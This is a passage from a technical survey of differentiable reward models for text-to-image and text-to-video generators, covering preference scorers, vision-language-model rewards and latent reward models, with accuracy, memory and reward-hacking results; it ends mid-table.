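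Wu and colleagues collected people's choices between pictures from ten better generators and tested the reward models on them. PickScore's accuracy fell from 79.8 percent on the HPD v2 test set to 67.8 percent on the new test set. HPS v2's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 73.2 percent, and version 2.1's from 84.1 to 74.8. But a single person's accuracy also fell, from 78.1 to 65.4 percent. Much of the drop probably occurred because the new pictures were closer in quality, which makes choices between them harder to predict.

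The results on HPDv3 are stronger evidence of a weakness in the models themselves. According to *HPSv3* (2025), this dataset contains 1.17 million comparisons covering early and recent generators, as well as real photographs of high and low quality. All four older models score below 66 percent on it. HPSv3 reaches 76 percent, so the choices are more predictable than the older models' results suggest. Part of that lead comes from training on the same dataset, but UnifiedReward also reaches 72 percent.

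### Appeal and fidelity in one number

ImageReward, PickScore and HPS each learn a single number from people's choices between images, so a gain in appeal can make up for a loss of fidelity. For example, a person may prefer a picture with beautiful light and a six-fingered hand to one with dull light and a normal hand. Their choice doesn't show that they disliked the hand. A generator trained on that number can therefore learn to make images more appealing but less faithful.

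Zhang and colleagues tested how well the single numbers predict each kind of judgment in their dataset:

| Model | Overall | Aesthetics | Match to prompt | Detail quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
| ImageReward | 67.5 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

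PickScore predicts overall choices better than CLIP similarity but is 12 points worse at judging the match to the prompt. This fits an observation by Kirstain and colleagues, who found that PickScore often gave prettier pictures a higher score than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of the prompt. On detail quality, PickScore is only 7 points better than guessing. Its gradient is therefore unlikely to be a reliable way to repair faces and hands. (The table leaves out HPS because the published results for versions 1 and 2 are almost identical in every column, which looks like a mistake.)

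MPS uses one network for all four judgments. Each judgment has its own word list, such as "light", "color" and "tone" for aesthetics or "face", "hands" and "texture" for detail quality. The network compares this list with the prompt and hides the prompt words that are not closely related to it. Cross-attention then combines the remaining words with the picture, and a scaled dot product gives the score. The loss is PickScore's loss summed over the four judgments. Hiding words involves a hard threshold, which would normally block a gradient, but it depends only on the prompt and the word list, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is unaffected.

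This design should let a developer give detail quality its own weight in a reward. Without the word lists, the same network was 58.8 percent accurate on detail quality, so the lists account for nearly all of the improvement there. Four separately trained networks did worse than the single one on every judgment, with 76.8 percent accuracy on detail quality. However, these results all come from one dataset and one group of annotators. The 2026 comparison tests only overall preference, where MPS averages just 0.4 points higher than HPS v2.

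### Detail that the prompt does not mention

A short prompt such as "a cat on a sofa" leaves most of the picture unspecified. People may like a richly furnished room with evening light, but those details don't improve the match to the prompt. Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) that models built on text matching give such pictures lower scores.

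They divide the information in a picture $v$ into the part it shares with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and the remainder, $I(v|t)$. They then approximate CLIP similarity as

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}} .$$

If the prompt contains 4 units of information and the picture contains exactly those 4, the result is 1. If the picture contains 12 more units, the result falls to 0.5. CLIP doesn't measure information, so this is more of an analogy than a derivation. But extra detail in the picture may similarly turn the image vector away from the text vector, which lowers the cosine.

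To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model rewrite short prompts in more detail, then generated pictures from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. With the detailed prompts, the average aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.78, while CLIP similarity fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914. PickScore fell from 22.034 to 22.012, a drop too small to matter. Under PickScore's formula, a gap of 0.022 means a 50.5 percent preference for the higher-scoring picture. So on average, the preference models scored the pictures from detailed prompts only slightly lower.

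Ba and colleagues then built a dataset of 360,000 triplets called Pick-High. Two pictures in each triplet come from Pick-a-Pic, where a user had chosen one over the other. The third comes from a newer generator with a rewritten prompt, and the researchers ranked it above both. They used the triplets to train two scores:

- **ICT** (image-contained-text) measures how much of the prompt appears in the picture. The training target for a Pick-a-Pic picture is roughly $\min(\text{CLIP}/\theta,\,1)$, where $\theta$ is a threshold, so the target stops rising once the match is good enough. The newer picture always gets a target of 1.
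- **HP** (high preference) ignores the prompt and learns to score the three pictures in the assigned order, with a minimum margin between them.

Multiplying the two gives a combined score, ICT-HP. Its average accuracy on triplets was 88.8 percent, against 79.0 for PickScore. But the average hides an important difference between the comparisons:

| Model | User's choice over rejected picture | Newer picture over user's choice |
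|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPS v2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| ICT-HP | 66.4 | 100 |

Only the first column uses human votes, and PickScore leads ICT-HP by 8 points there. The second column always counts the newer picture as correct, so a perfect score may only mean that ICT-HP learned to tell new generators from old ones. PickScore also rated the newer picture higher three times out of four, which does not suggest a strong bias against rich detail.

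The better evidence for the new scores comes from using them as rewards. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on each reward with DRaFT-K and tested the results on GenEval, where the original model scored 0.69. Training on CLIP similarity collapsed and ended at 0.13. PickScore lowered the score to 0.66, partly because of colour errors. HPS v2 left it at 0.69, ImageReward and ICT-HP raised it to 0.70, and ICT alone raised it to 0.71. Apart from the collapse, these differences are small.

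The user study found larger differences. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, judging visual appeal and how well the pictures matched the prompt. They preferred the ICT-HP model to the original in 67 percent of comparisons and to the PickScore-trained model in 71 percent. The model trained on HP alone beat the original more often, in 71 percent, although its reward ignores the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 probably already followed most of these prompts well enough, so there was more to gain from making the pictures look better.

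## Can a vision-language model be a differentiable reward?

A vision-language model (VLM) can be a differentiable reward if its score is a number computed inside the network rather than text it has generated. Developers can get such a number by adding a small output network that produces a score, or by using the probability that the VLM assigns to the word "yes". If the VLM generates "8 out of 10" as text, or generates reasoning before its answer, the gradient stops at the first sampled word.

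VLMs could check how well a picture matches its prompt more closely than CLIP-based rewards do. Unlike CLIP, a VLM processes the picture and the prompt together, so it can relate individual words to individual parts of the picture.

### A score from an added output network

*HPSv3* adds a small network to Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM with 7 billion weights, and trains the whole model on human choices. Every step from pixels to score is differentiable, so the gradient reaches the image, as it does with PickScore. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) uses almost the same design to judge whether objects are in the right places.

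HPSv3 was trained on 1.52 million comparisons. About 650,000 were new, and the rest came from HPD v2, Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and the choices of Midjourney users. Between 9 and 19 people judged each new pair, and training used only pairs where confidence in the label was at least 95 percent. This filter removes many labelling errors, but also pairs on which people really disagree.

For each picture, HPSv3 outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$ instead of a single score. The loss treats the score as a random draw from a normal distribution and averages the Bradley-Terry formula over the draws:

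$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}\right], \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, s_i^2).$$

Suppose the first picture's mean score is 2 points higher than the second's. If neither score has any spread, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first picture is 88 percent. If both scores have a standard deviation of 2, it falls to about 73 percent. When the person actually chose the second picture, the added spread lowers the loss from 2.13 to about 1.30, so a mislabelled pair distorts training less.

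Treating uncertainty this way helped less than using a larger network. On HPDv3's test set, a CLIP model with the same training was 63.5 percent accurate, while Qwen2-VL-7B reached 76.3 percent with the ordinary loss and 76.9 percent with the uncertainty loss. But the 2-billion-weight version of Qwen2-VL did worse than CLIP on three of the four test sets, so a VLM isn't automatically better. The training data mattered about as much as the network. When the developers trained the 7-billion-weight model on HPD v2 alone, it was only 66.6 percent accurate on HPDv3.

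HPSv3's scores also have a much wider range than the cosines of earlier versions. Average scores for 11 generators run from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors, so the reward weight has to change again.

### The probability of "yes"

It is also possible to use a VLM without training it on preferences. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced VQAScore, which turns the prompt into a yes-or-no question. For the prompt "the moon is over the cow", the question is whether the picture shows this. The score is the probability that the answer begins with "Yes":

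$$P_{\text{yes}} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}},$$

where the logit $\ell_k$ is the raw score that the VLM gives to token $k$ of its vocabulary.

If "yes" and "no" have nearly all the probability, only the gap between their logits matters. Writing $d = \ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}$, the gradients with respect to the pixels are

$$\nabla_x P_{\text{yes}} = P_{\text{yes}}(1-P_{\text{yes}})\,\nabla_x d, \qquad \nabla_x \log P_{\text{yes}} = (1-P_{\text{yes}})\,\nabla_x d .$$

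The factor in front of $\nabla_x d$ depends on how confident the VLM already is:

| Probability of "yes" | Factor for the probability | Factor for its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

The plain probability is almost flat at both ends, so a picture that clearly violates the prompt gets as weak a gradient as one that clearly satisfies it, even though the first picture needs the most correction. Taking the logarithm gives the first picture a strong gradient. The gradient still vanishes when the VLM is confident of "yes", which is useful if the picture is right but leaves no way to correct it if the VLM is wrong. Using $d$ itself as the reward would avoid this. But $d$ has no upper limit, so training would keep raising it after the picture was good enough, which probably encourages reward hacking.

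The probability also contains more information than the answer. In one test, Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, answered "yes" to 80 percent of the questions whose correct answer was "no". Even with this bias, the probability of "yes" can be higher for the right picture than for the wrong one. *TIFA* (2023) instead splits the prompt into multiple-choice questions and counts the VLM's correct answers, but this count has no useful gradient.

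On Winoground, the test with reordered captions, VQAScore got 46.0 percent of items fully right, compared with 7.8 percent for CLIPScore, 6.8 percent for PickScore and 85.5 percent for people. Random scoring would get 16.7 percent. On items that require skills such as counting, comparison or logic, VQAScore got 51.1 percent right and CLIPScore 4.4 percent. Both VQAScore results come from a VLM that Lin and colleagues trained themselves. With LLaVA-1.5, VQAScore got 29.8 percent of all items right.

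Newer scorers build on VQAScore, although it doesn't measure whether a picture is attractive. *DEPICT* (2026) combines the answer probability for VQAScore's original question with those for narrower questions. *RewardDance* (2025) trains VLMs with up to 26 billion weights to express a reward as the probability of "yes", and reports that larger VLMs lead to better generators.

### Why written judgements block the gradient

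A VLM generates text one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible token and then picking one. A tiny change to a pixel changes the probabilities slightly but usually leaves the choice the same. A written rating therefore stays at 8 and then jumps to 9, which provides no useful gradient. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, would restore one.

This is harder to fix when the VLM reasons before it answers. The probability of a final "yes" then depends on the image both directly and through the written reasoning. If the text stays fixed during the backward pass, only the direct dependence contributes to the gradient. Suppose the prompt asks for three apples and the VLM's reasoning includes "there are four apples". Removing an apple from the image should make "yes" more likely, but the reasoning would still include "four", so the gradient may be weak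 or misleading.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) classifies RewardDance and UnifiedReward, another VLM trained on preferences, as generative reward models, meaning that the reward comes from the VLM's output tokens. Such a model can supply a gradient if the developer computes the reward from token probabilities, but not if the developer computes it from the finished text.

### Training a generator on a frozen VLM's answers

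*Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) backpropagates from a VLM's answer into the one-step generator FLUX.1-schnell. The reward is the log-probability of the desired answer, and only LoRA weights in the generator change. Training takes at most three minutes on one A100 GPU, but the weights are specific to a single prompt and question.

The researchers tested this on prompts that require common sense, such as a pen in a glass of water, which should look bent. The share of correct pictures rose from 24.4 to 44.5 percent. Having a language model write a more detailed prompt instead raised it to 50.7 percent, and combining the two raised it to 62.0 percent. The method can also handle requests that are hard to put into words. For example, the researchers pasted a colour palette onto the bottom of each picture and asked the VLM whether the colours matched.

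*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trains the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B using the vision-language model (VLM) Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a differentiable reward. A language model splits each caption into elements such as objects, colours and motion, and writes questions about them. Other questions cover physics, such as objects passing through each other, and visual quality, such as blur and flicker. For the physics and quality questions, the VLM also receives a real video with the same caption for comparison.

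The target for each question is a yes-or-no answer with an explanation of fewer than 50 words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B generates these targets once, before training. The generator then learns to make videos that raise their average log-probability:

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,t} \log P\big(y_{i,t} \mid \text{video(s)},\, q_i,\, y_{i,<t}\big),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the target for question $q_i$, and $M$ is the total number of target tokens. The VLM doesn't write anything at this stage. It receives the earlier words of the target and outputs a probability for the next one, so even a long explanation has a gradient. The gradient passes through the VLM to 10 of the video's 49 frames, then through a decoder and the last 4 of 25 sampling steps to the generator's weights.

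Diffusion-DRF raised the generator's score on VBench-2.0, a set of automatic video tests, from 52.99 to 55.38. Training with VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human preferences, raised it to 53.55, and training with PickScore lowered it to 49.62. Sixteen annotators judged which videos followed their prompts better. They preferred the generator trained with Diffusion-DRF in 29 percent of comparisons and the original in 17 percent, and saw no clear difference in the rest. They did not compare it with the generator trained with VideoAlign.

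Simpler versions show where the gain comes from:

| Training signal | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 52.99 |
| One question: does the video match the prompt? | 53.70 |
| All questions, answers without explanations | 53.30 |
| Answers and explanations, without real videos | 53.15 |
| Explanations taken from other examples | 52.47 |
| Only questions about the prompt's content | 52.15 |
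| Full method | 55.38 |

Removing either the explanations or the matching real videos eliminates nearly all of the gain. So although the method needs no human preference data, it needs a real video for every training prompt. Training only on questions about the prompt's content, which did not penalise distorted bodies, made the generator worse overall and lowered its score for realistic people from 80.65 to 74.88.

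The researchers also checked whether the gradient concentrates on actual errors. They added blur, noise or frozen frames to parts of 200 videos. These defects filled about 10 percent of each video but received 25 percent of the gradient, compared with about 13 percent when the targets had no explanations. In a second set of videos, the gradient from the prompt questions barely favoured defects in backgrounds that the caption didn't mention, but the gradients from the physics and quality questions did favour them.

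Diffusion-DRF still collapses after about 3,000 training steps. With explanations of more than 100 words, the score reached 54.85 after 2,000 steps and fell to 51.89 after 3,000. The method also rewards one particular wording, so a good video can lose reward if a different explanation would describe it better.

*PromptEcho* (2026), which uses a frozen Qwen3-VL-32B as a reward for reinforcement learning, points out that developers can switch to a stronger VLM without collecting new annotations. But freezing the VLM doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. The single-question version of Diffusion-DRF also used a frozen VLM, and its score declined during long training much as VideoAlign's did.

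### Memory, resolution and speed

Kao and colleagues estimate that scoring one image with a VLM-based reward takes about 160 times as much computation as with a CLIP-based one. The weights alone of a 7-billion-parameter VLM take up 14 GB at 16-bit precision.

Diffusion-DRF used 75 GB of memory on each of 16 GPUs, even with a specially trained lightweight decoder. With only two sampling steps in the backward pass, switching to the original decoder raised memory use from 63 to 81 GB. Scoring latents directly would avoid the decoder.

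Each Diffusion-DRF training step took 23.7 seconds, close to VideoAlign's 22.5 and much less than Flow-GRPO's 75. However, Diffusion-DRF reached its best result after 1,500 steps and VideoAlign after 500, partly because Diffusion-DRF kept improving after VideoAlign had begun to decline. Diffusion-DRF's best result was 1.83 points higher and took about 3.2 times as many GPU-hours to reach.

VLMs also shrink their input. HPSv3's training pictures had about as many pixels as a 448 by 448 square, four times CLIP's usual input. When a 1024 by 1024 picture is shrunk to that size, each pixel still covers about five original ones. As with CLIP, developers have to replace any preprocessing code that breaks the gradient.

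For video, leaving out frames saves memory but can hide errors. With 2 frames instead of 10, Diffusion-DRF's score fell to 50.83, below the original generator's.

VLM-based rewards also work best on finished outputs. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) found that VideoAlign's scores fluctuated across denoising stages, which makes them unreliable for training early steps.

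### Prompt details lost when optimising HPSv3

A VLM's ability to check details helps only if the reward uses it. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, then prompted the trained generator for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

They compared HPSv3 with a reward made of 20 written rules. A language model proposed rules by explaining people's choices in 256 pairs of pictures, and a regression selected the most predictive ones and gave each a weight. Qwen3-VL-8B then judged whether a picture satisfied each rule, and the reward was the weighted sum of the "yes" probabilities. The table gives results on two tests of prompt following, each with short and long prompts:

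| Reward | TIIF, short / long | UniGenBench++, short / long |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 65.3 / 62.7 | 61.0 / 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 / 64.3 | 58.8 / 62.6 |
| Rules learned from HPSv3's data | 71.6 / 67.9 | 62.7 / 66.9 |

Training on HPSv3 improved some aspects of prompt following and worsened others. On TIIF's short prompts, the score for written text rose from 45.7 to 62.0. On UniGenBench++'s short prompts, the score for actions fell from 61.1 to 55.5 and the score for style fell from 87.6 to 81.2.

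HPSv3's training data may partly explain these losses. Raters were instructed to consider detail, artistry and other qualities, not only how well the picture matched the text. A more attractive picture could therefore win despite missing part of the prompt.

Kao and colleagues used Flow-GRPO for these experiments, which doesn't use the reward's gradient, so the weakness they found is in the reward itself. The rule-based reward is differentiable in principle, because the rules are fixed and the "yes" probabilities vary smoothly with the pixels. It needs 20 VLM runs per picture, but memory wouldn't have to grow twentyfold. A program could compute the pixel gradient for one rule at a time, add up the gradients, and run a single backward pass through the decoder and the sampler.

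## Can the reward be computed on latents, without decoding an image?

Yes, a latent reward model scores the latent itself, so the gradient never passes through the decoder. Developers usually build one from the generator's own network. The best latent reward models for images predict people's choices nearly as well as HPSv3 and need much less memory. However, a generator can quickly learn to exploit such a model, and each model works only with generators that share its latent space.

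### What decoding costs

Decoding is especially demanding for video. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, backpropagating through the decoder for all 81 frames of a clip exhausted the GPUs' memory. Decoding only the first frame used 55 GB and took 72 seconds per training step, while scoring the latent of the whole clip used 67 GB and took 51 seconds.

Scorers for decoded pictures also do poorly on half-finished samples. Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, decoded noisy latents and tested whether a VLM, Qwen3-VL, scored the correct prompt higher than about six altered ones. When the latents were 47 percent noise, it succeeded for 58 percent of the pictures. At 78 percent noise, it succeeded for 5 percent, while guessing would give about 14 percent. Fine-tuning the VLM on noisy pictures raised these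 figures to 92 and 67 percent. A latent scorer called DeFlowCritic reached 97 and 91 percent. The test put the VLM at a disadvantage, because a one-step clean estimate would have given it a less noisy picture to score.

Policy-gradient methods can use scores on half-finished samples to identify which sampling steps helped. Direct methods can use them to train early steps without scoring a blurry estimate of the final image.

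### Turning a generator into a scorer

A generator must already extract a lot of information from a noisy latent to predict a velocity. Most current generators are stacks of transformer blocks, and each block outputs a list of numbers, called features, for every patch of the latent. Developers keep some or all of these blocks and add a small network, called the head, that condenses the features into one score. LaSRO's surrogate similarly used half of SDXL's denoising network. All these operations are differentiable, so the score has a gradient with respect to the latent.

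The training data can be human choices between finished pictures. The VAE's encoder turns both pictures into latents, training adds noise to them, and the scorer learns to score the chosen one higher. This assumes the better picture is still better under noise, which becomes less certain as the noise hides more of the difference between the two.

The scorer is much more accurate when it starts from a pretrained generator's weights. In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same scorer from the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) and from random weights. After one pass through the data, the pretrained version was 71.9 percent accurate on HPDv3 and the randomly initialized version 59.3 percent. Two more passes raised the randomly initialized version only to 63.0 percent. A higher-resolution version of the pretrained scorer was 74.0 percent accurate on clean latents,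 73.0 percent at half noise and 65.1 percent at three-quarters noise.

LRM-SD1.5 and LRM-SDXL are earlier models of this kind, named after the generators they come from. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced them to select training examples. At a sampling step, the generator produces several candidate latents, the reward model rates them, and the ratings determine which candidates the generator learns to prefer. An older method, SPO, skipped the noisiest quarter of the time range because its reward model was inaccurate there. The latent reward models made that range usable, and examples from high noise levels turned out to be important.

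### DiNa-LRM

DiNa-LRM (Liu et al., February 2026) is a general-purpose scorer for finished latents, although it is trained on noisy ones. It takes image and prompt features from blocks 4, 8 and 12 of SD3.5-M. Its scoring head rescales and shifts these features according to the noise level, then uses four learned query vectors to gather information from them through cross-attention. A small network turns the average of the four results into a score. Training used about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3 and updated only the head and LoRA weights in the backbone.

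The training formula is a version of the Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function. It treats a person's impression of a picture as the picture's score plus a normally distributed error. Liu and colleagues make the error's variance grow with the noise in the latent. For pictures $A$ and $B$ whose latents contain a share $t$ of noise,

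$$P(A \succ B \mid t,c) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(A_t,t,c)-r(B_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{2\,(k\,t^2+\sigma_u^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $k=2$ and $\sigma_u=0.1$. Suppose that $A$ scores 0.5 higher. With no noise, the predicted chance that people prefer $A$ is nearly 100 percent. At $t=0.4$ it is 73 percent, and at $t=0.8$ it is 62 percent. A nearly unrecognisable latent therefore needs a much larger lead to justify the same confidence.

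The trained model gives the chosen picture a larger lead at high noise. On HPDv3, the average lead was 0.27 at $t=0.01$, 0.93 at $t=0.4$ and 1.41 at $t=0.8$, which the formula converts to preferences of 97, 87 and 81 percent. Scores from different noise levels are therefore not on the same scale, and a developer who changes the noise level probably has to change the reward weight too.

The loss is $1-\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the choice people made. The loss can't exceed 1, so a mislabelled pair has a limited effect.

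Training at many noise levels mainly helps on unfamiliar data. When Liu and colleagues trained only on clean latents, accuracy was 74.4 percent on HPDv3 and 59.2 percent on HPDv2. Training at random noise levels with a constant error variance raised these to 75.1 and 78.7 percent, and letting the variance grow with the noise gave 75.0 and 82.1 percent.

DiNa-LRM adds noise to a finished latent, up to $t=0.4$, before scoring it. Accuracy is highest when $t$ is between about 0.3 and 0.7, and lower on clean latents, plausibly because moderate noise keeps the picture's content but hides differences that people don't care about. The noise also makes the score random, but this rarely changes rankings. Across ten repeated scorings of a pair at $t=0.4$, an average of 2.3 percent contradicted the majority ordering.

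The model can also combine several noise levels. It extracts features at $t=0.2$, 0.5 and 0.7, joins them into one long list and runs the head once. The table compares pairwise accuracy, in percent, with two other scorers:

| Model | ImageReward test set | HPD v2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRM-SDXL | 60.4 | 71.2 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 |
| DiNa-LRM, one level | 60.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
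| DiNa-LRM, three levels | 61.8 | 84.3 | 74.9 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| HPSv3 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |

DiNa-LRM's lead over LRM-SDXL is largest on HPDv3, the source of its training data, and it has no lead on ImageReward's test set. A version of DiNa-LRM built on SDXL averaged 71.6 percent, so the newer backbone doesn't explain the improvement. The training data may explain much of it, because LRM-SDXL trained on Pick-a-Pic. On GenAI-Bench, which neither model trained on, DiNa-LRM scores slightly below the much older PickScore, at 70.0 percent.

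Larger generators didn't make better scorers. The version built on FLUX.1-dev (12 billion weights) averaged 69.9 percent, and the one built on Z-Image-Turbo (7 billion) averaged 70.2 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger networks spread the useful information over more blocks. Using 20 blocks of SD3.5-M instead of 12 raised the average to 72.8 percent.

DiNa-LRM supplies a gradient as well as a score. Liu and colleagues used it to train SD3.5-M with ReFL for 150 updates. They mixed noise into ReFL's one-step clean estimate $\hat z_0$, so the reward was the score of $0.6\,\hat z_0 + 0.4\,\epsilon$. Backpropagating through this mixture only scales the gradient by 0.6. The proxy reward and PickScore, which they had kept out of training, both rose faster than in an otherwise identical run with HPSv3.

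For a 1024 by 1024 pixel image, a ReFL update with DiNa-LRM needed 51.4 percent less peak memory than one with HPSv3, and computing the reward took 71.1 percent fewer arithmetic operations. Only part of the saving comes from skipping the decoder, because DiNa-LRM is also smaller. It uses 12 blocks of a network with about 2 billion weights, while HPSv3 has 7 billion.

Much longer training with Flow-GRPO caused reward hacking. The generator added people who weren't in the prompt and drifted towards an anime style. HPSv3 also gave a high score to a picture with an unrequested person. It shares training data with the latent reward model, so the bias may come from that data and not from the use of latents.

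### Gradients at any noise level for video

DiNa-LRM still scores an estimate of the finished picture. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* introduces process reward feedback learning (PRFL), which scores the partly denoised latent directly. Its reward model, PAVRM, consists of the first 8 of Wan2.1-14B's 40 blocks, followed by an attention layer and a three-layer network. It was trained on about 24,000 generated videos of people, which professional annotators had labelled good or bad for motion and body shape.

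Each PRFL update picks a random noise level $s$ and runs the sampler down to just above it without recording anything. The next step, of length $h$, runs with recording on and produces the latent $z_s$, which the reward model scores at that noise level. The gradient with respect to the generator's weights is

$$-h\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{z_s}\,r(z_s,s,c).$$

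The gradient contains one network call and no product of Jacobians, but over many updates it reaches every part of the rollout. PRFL alternates these updates with ordinary training on real videos.

PAVRM was 84.2 percent accurate on average across noise levels, and 83.4 percent in the noisiest fifth. VideoAlign, which scores decoded videos, reached 78.8 percent on finished ones. But PAVRM, unlike VideoAlign, was trained on videos from the same source as the test. A version of PAVRM trained on Wan2.1's videos averaged 74.4 percent on videos from two other generators, while one trained on videos from those generators averaged 85.6 percent.

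The table shows how PRFL affected text-to-video generation. Dynamic degree is the percentage of videos with substantial motion, and human anatomy is the percentage of frames without detected body errors.

| Training | Dynamic degree, own test set | Dynamic degree, VBench | Human anatomy, VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 22.0 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| Real videos only | 44.0 | 62.5 | 84.8 |
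| ReFL with PickScore on the first frame | 38.0 | 62.5 | 84.9 |
| PRFL | 68.0 | 76.4 | 89.8 |

Training on real videos alone produced about two thirds of the gain in anatomy, so the reward accounts for only part of PRFL's improvement. The ReFL baseline is a weak comparison for motion because it uses a single frame, which can't show motion. In a study with 2,250 comparisons, the 30 participants also preferred PRFL's videos to those from the other training methods.

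PRFL needs the whole range of noise levels. Training on only the first third of sampling lowered dynamic degree on VBench to 48.6, below the original generator's score. Training on only the middle third matched the full method on dynamic degree but reached only 80.9 on anatomy.

### DeFlowCritic and GenRM-Flow

Two latent scorers from November 2026 supply only scores to the generator's training, although both consist of differentiable operations.

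DeFlowCritic, a scorer by Khan and colleagues, checks whether a picture contains the right objects, colours, counts and positions. It was trained without human preferences on about 5,000 pictures from GPT-Image-1.5, each with one correct prompt and several altered ones. For a picture of a pink cat and yellow scissors, a prompt with one wrong colour has a target score of 0.75, and a prompt with both objects wrong has a target score of 0.

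With DeFlowCritic as the reward for a fast version of Flow-GRPO, SD3.5-M reached 90.7 percent on GenEval, compared with 68.2 percent when trained with DiNa-LRM. But DeFlowCritic's training images follow GenEval's structure, and the generator was trained on GenEval's prompts. On GenEval2, a harder successor that wasn't used in training, the score rose from 18.1 to 21.4. Standard Flow-GRPO with GenEval's own rules as the reward reached 23.4 but took ten times as long to train. The fast version was just as fast with those rules, so the speedup doesn't come from scoring latents.

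DeFlowCritic can also choose among unfinished pictures. The generator starts eight pictures, stops at about 60 percent noise and completes only the one with the highest score. This raised the GenEval2 score to 24.1 with 444 network calls per picture. Choosing among eight finished pictures by CLIPScore gave 22.0 with 640 calls.

*GenRM-Flow* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) computes a reward without a scoring head, by comparing a generator that has already learned from human preferences with its original version. The method starts from the formula for the best generator under a Kullback-Leibler penalty. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \alpha\log(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{pretrained}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. TDM-R1's surrogate for images also compares two copies of a generator.

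The probabilities are hard to compute, so Fu and colleagues use errors in the predicted velocity instead:

$$\hat r(z_0,c) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\|v_{\text{ref}}(z_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-z_0)\|^2 - \|v_{\text{tuned}}(z_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-z_0)\|^2\Big].$$

GenRM-Flow scores a video highly if the tuned copy predicts its velocity more accurately than the reference copy does. On 4,800 held-out pairs, the version built on Wan2.1-14B was 89.0 percent accurate. PAVRM reached 82.6 percent and VideoAlign 78.3 percent after training on the same data, so this comparison is fairer than PAVRM's original one. Even in the noisiest fifth, GenRM-Flow was 84.6 percent accurate.

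In training, Fu and colleagues compare these scores within a group of videos for the same prompt, which cancels the unknown constant. Training on the raw scores made the generator collapse within about 250 updates. The method has to fully denoise each latent before scoring it, because the formula contains $z_0$. It then adds noise again, so it doesn't score the states that the sampler passed through.

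| Reward model | Generator behind it | What training uses |
|---|---|---|
| LRM-SD1.5, LRM-SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | Scores; gradients in a later ReFL test of LRM-SDXL |
| PAVRM, in PRFL | Wan2.1-14B | Gradients |
| DiNa-LRM | SD3.5-M | Gradients; scores with Flow-GRPO |
| DRM | SD3.5-M | Scores |
| DeFlowCritic | SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev | Scores |
| GenRM-Flow | Wan2.1 | Scores |

### Rapid exploitation of a frozen latent reward

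In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (September 2026) tested what happens when a generator keeps following the gradient of a fixed latent reward. They trained a scorer of the PAVRM type on pairs of videos, froze it and optimised Wan2.1-1.3B against it. Without any other training signal, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed grid patterns by update 24 and collapsed by update 100.

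They then added ordinary training on real videos as an anchor, as PRFL does. This slowed the damage:

| Update | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

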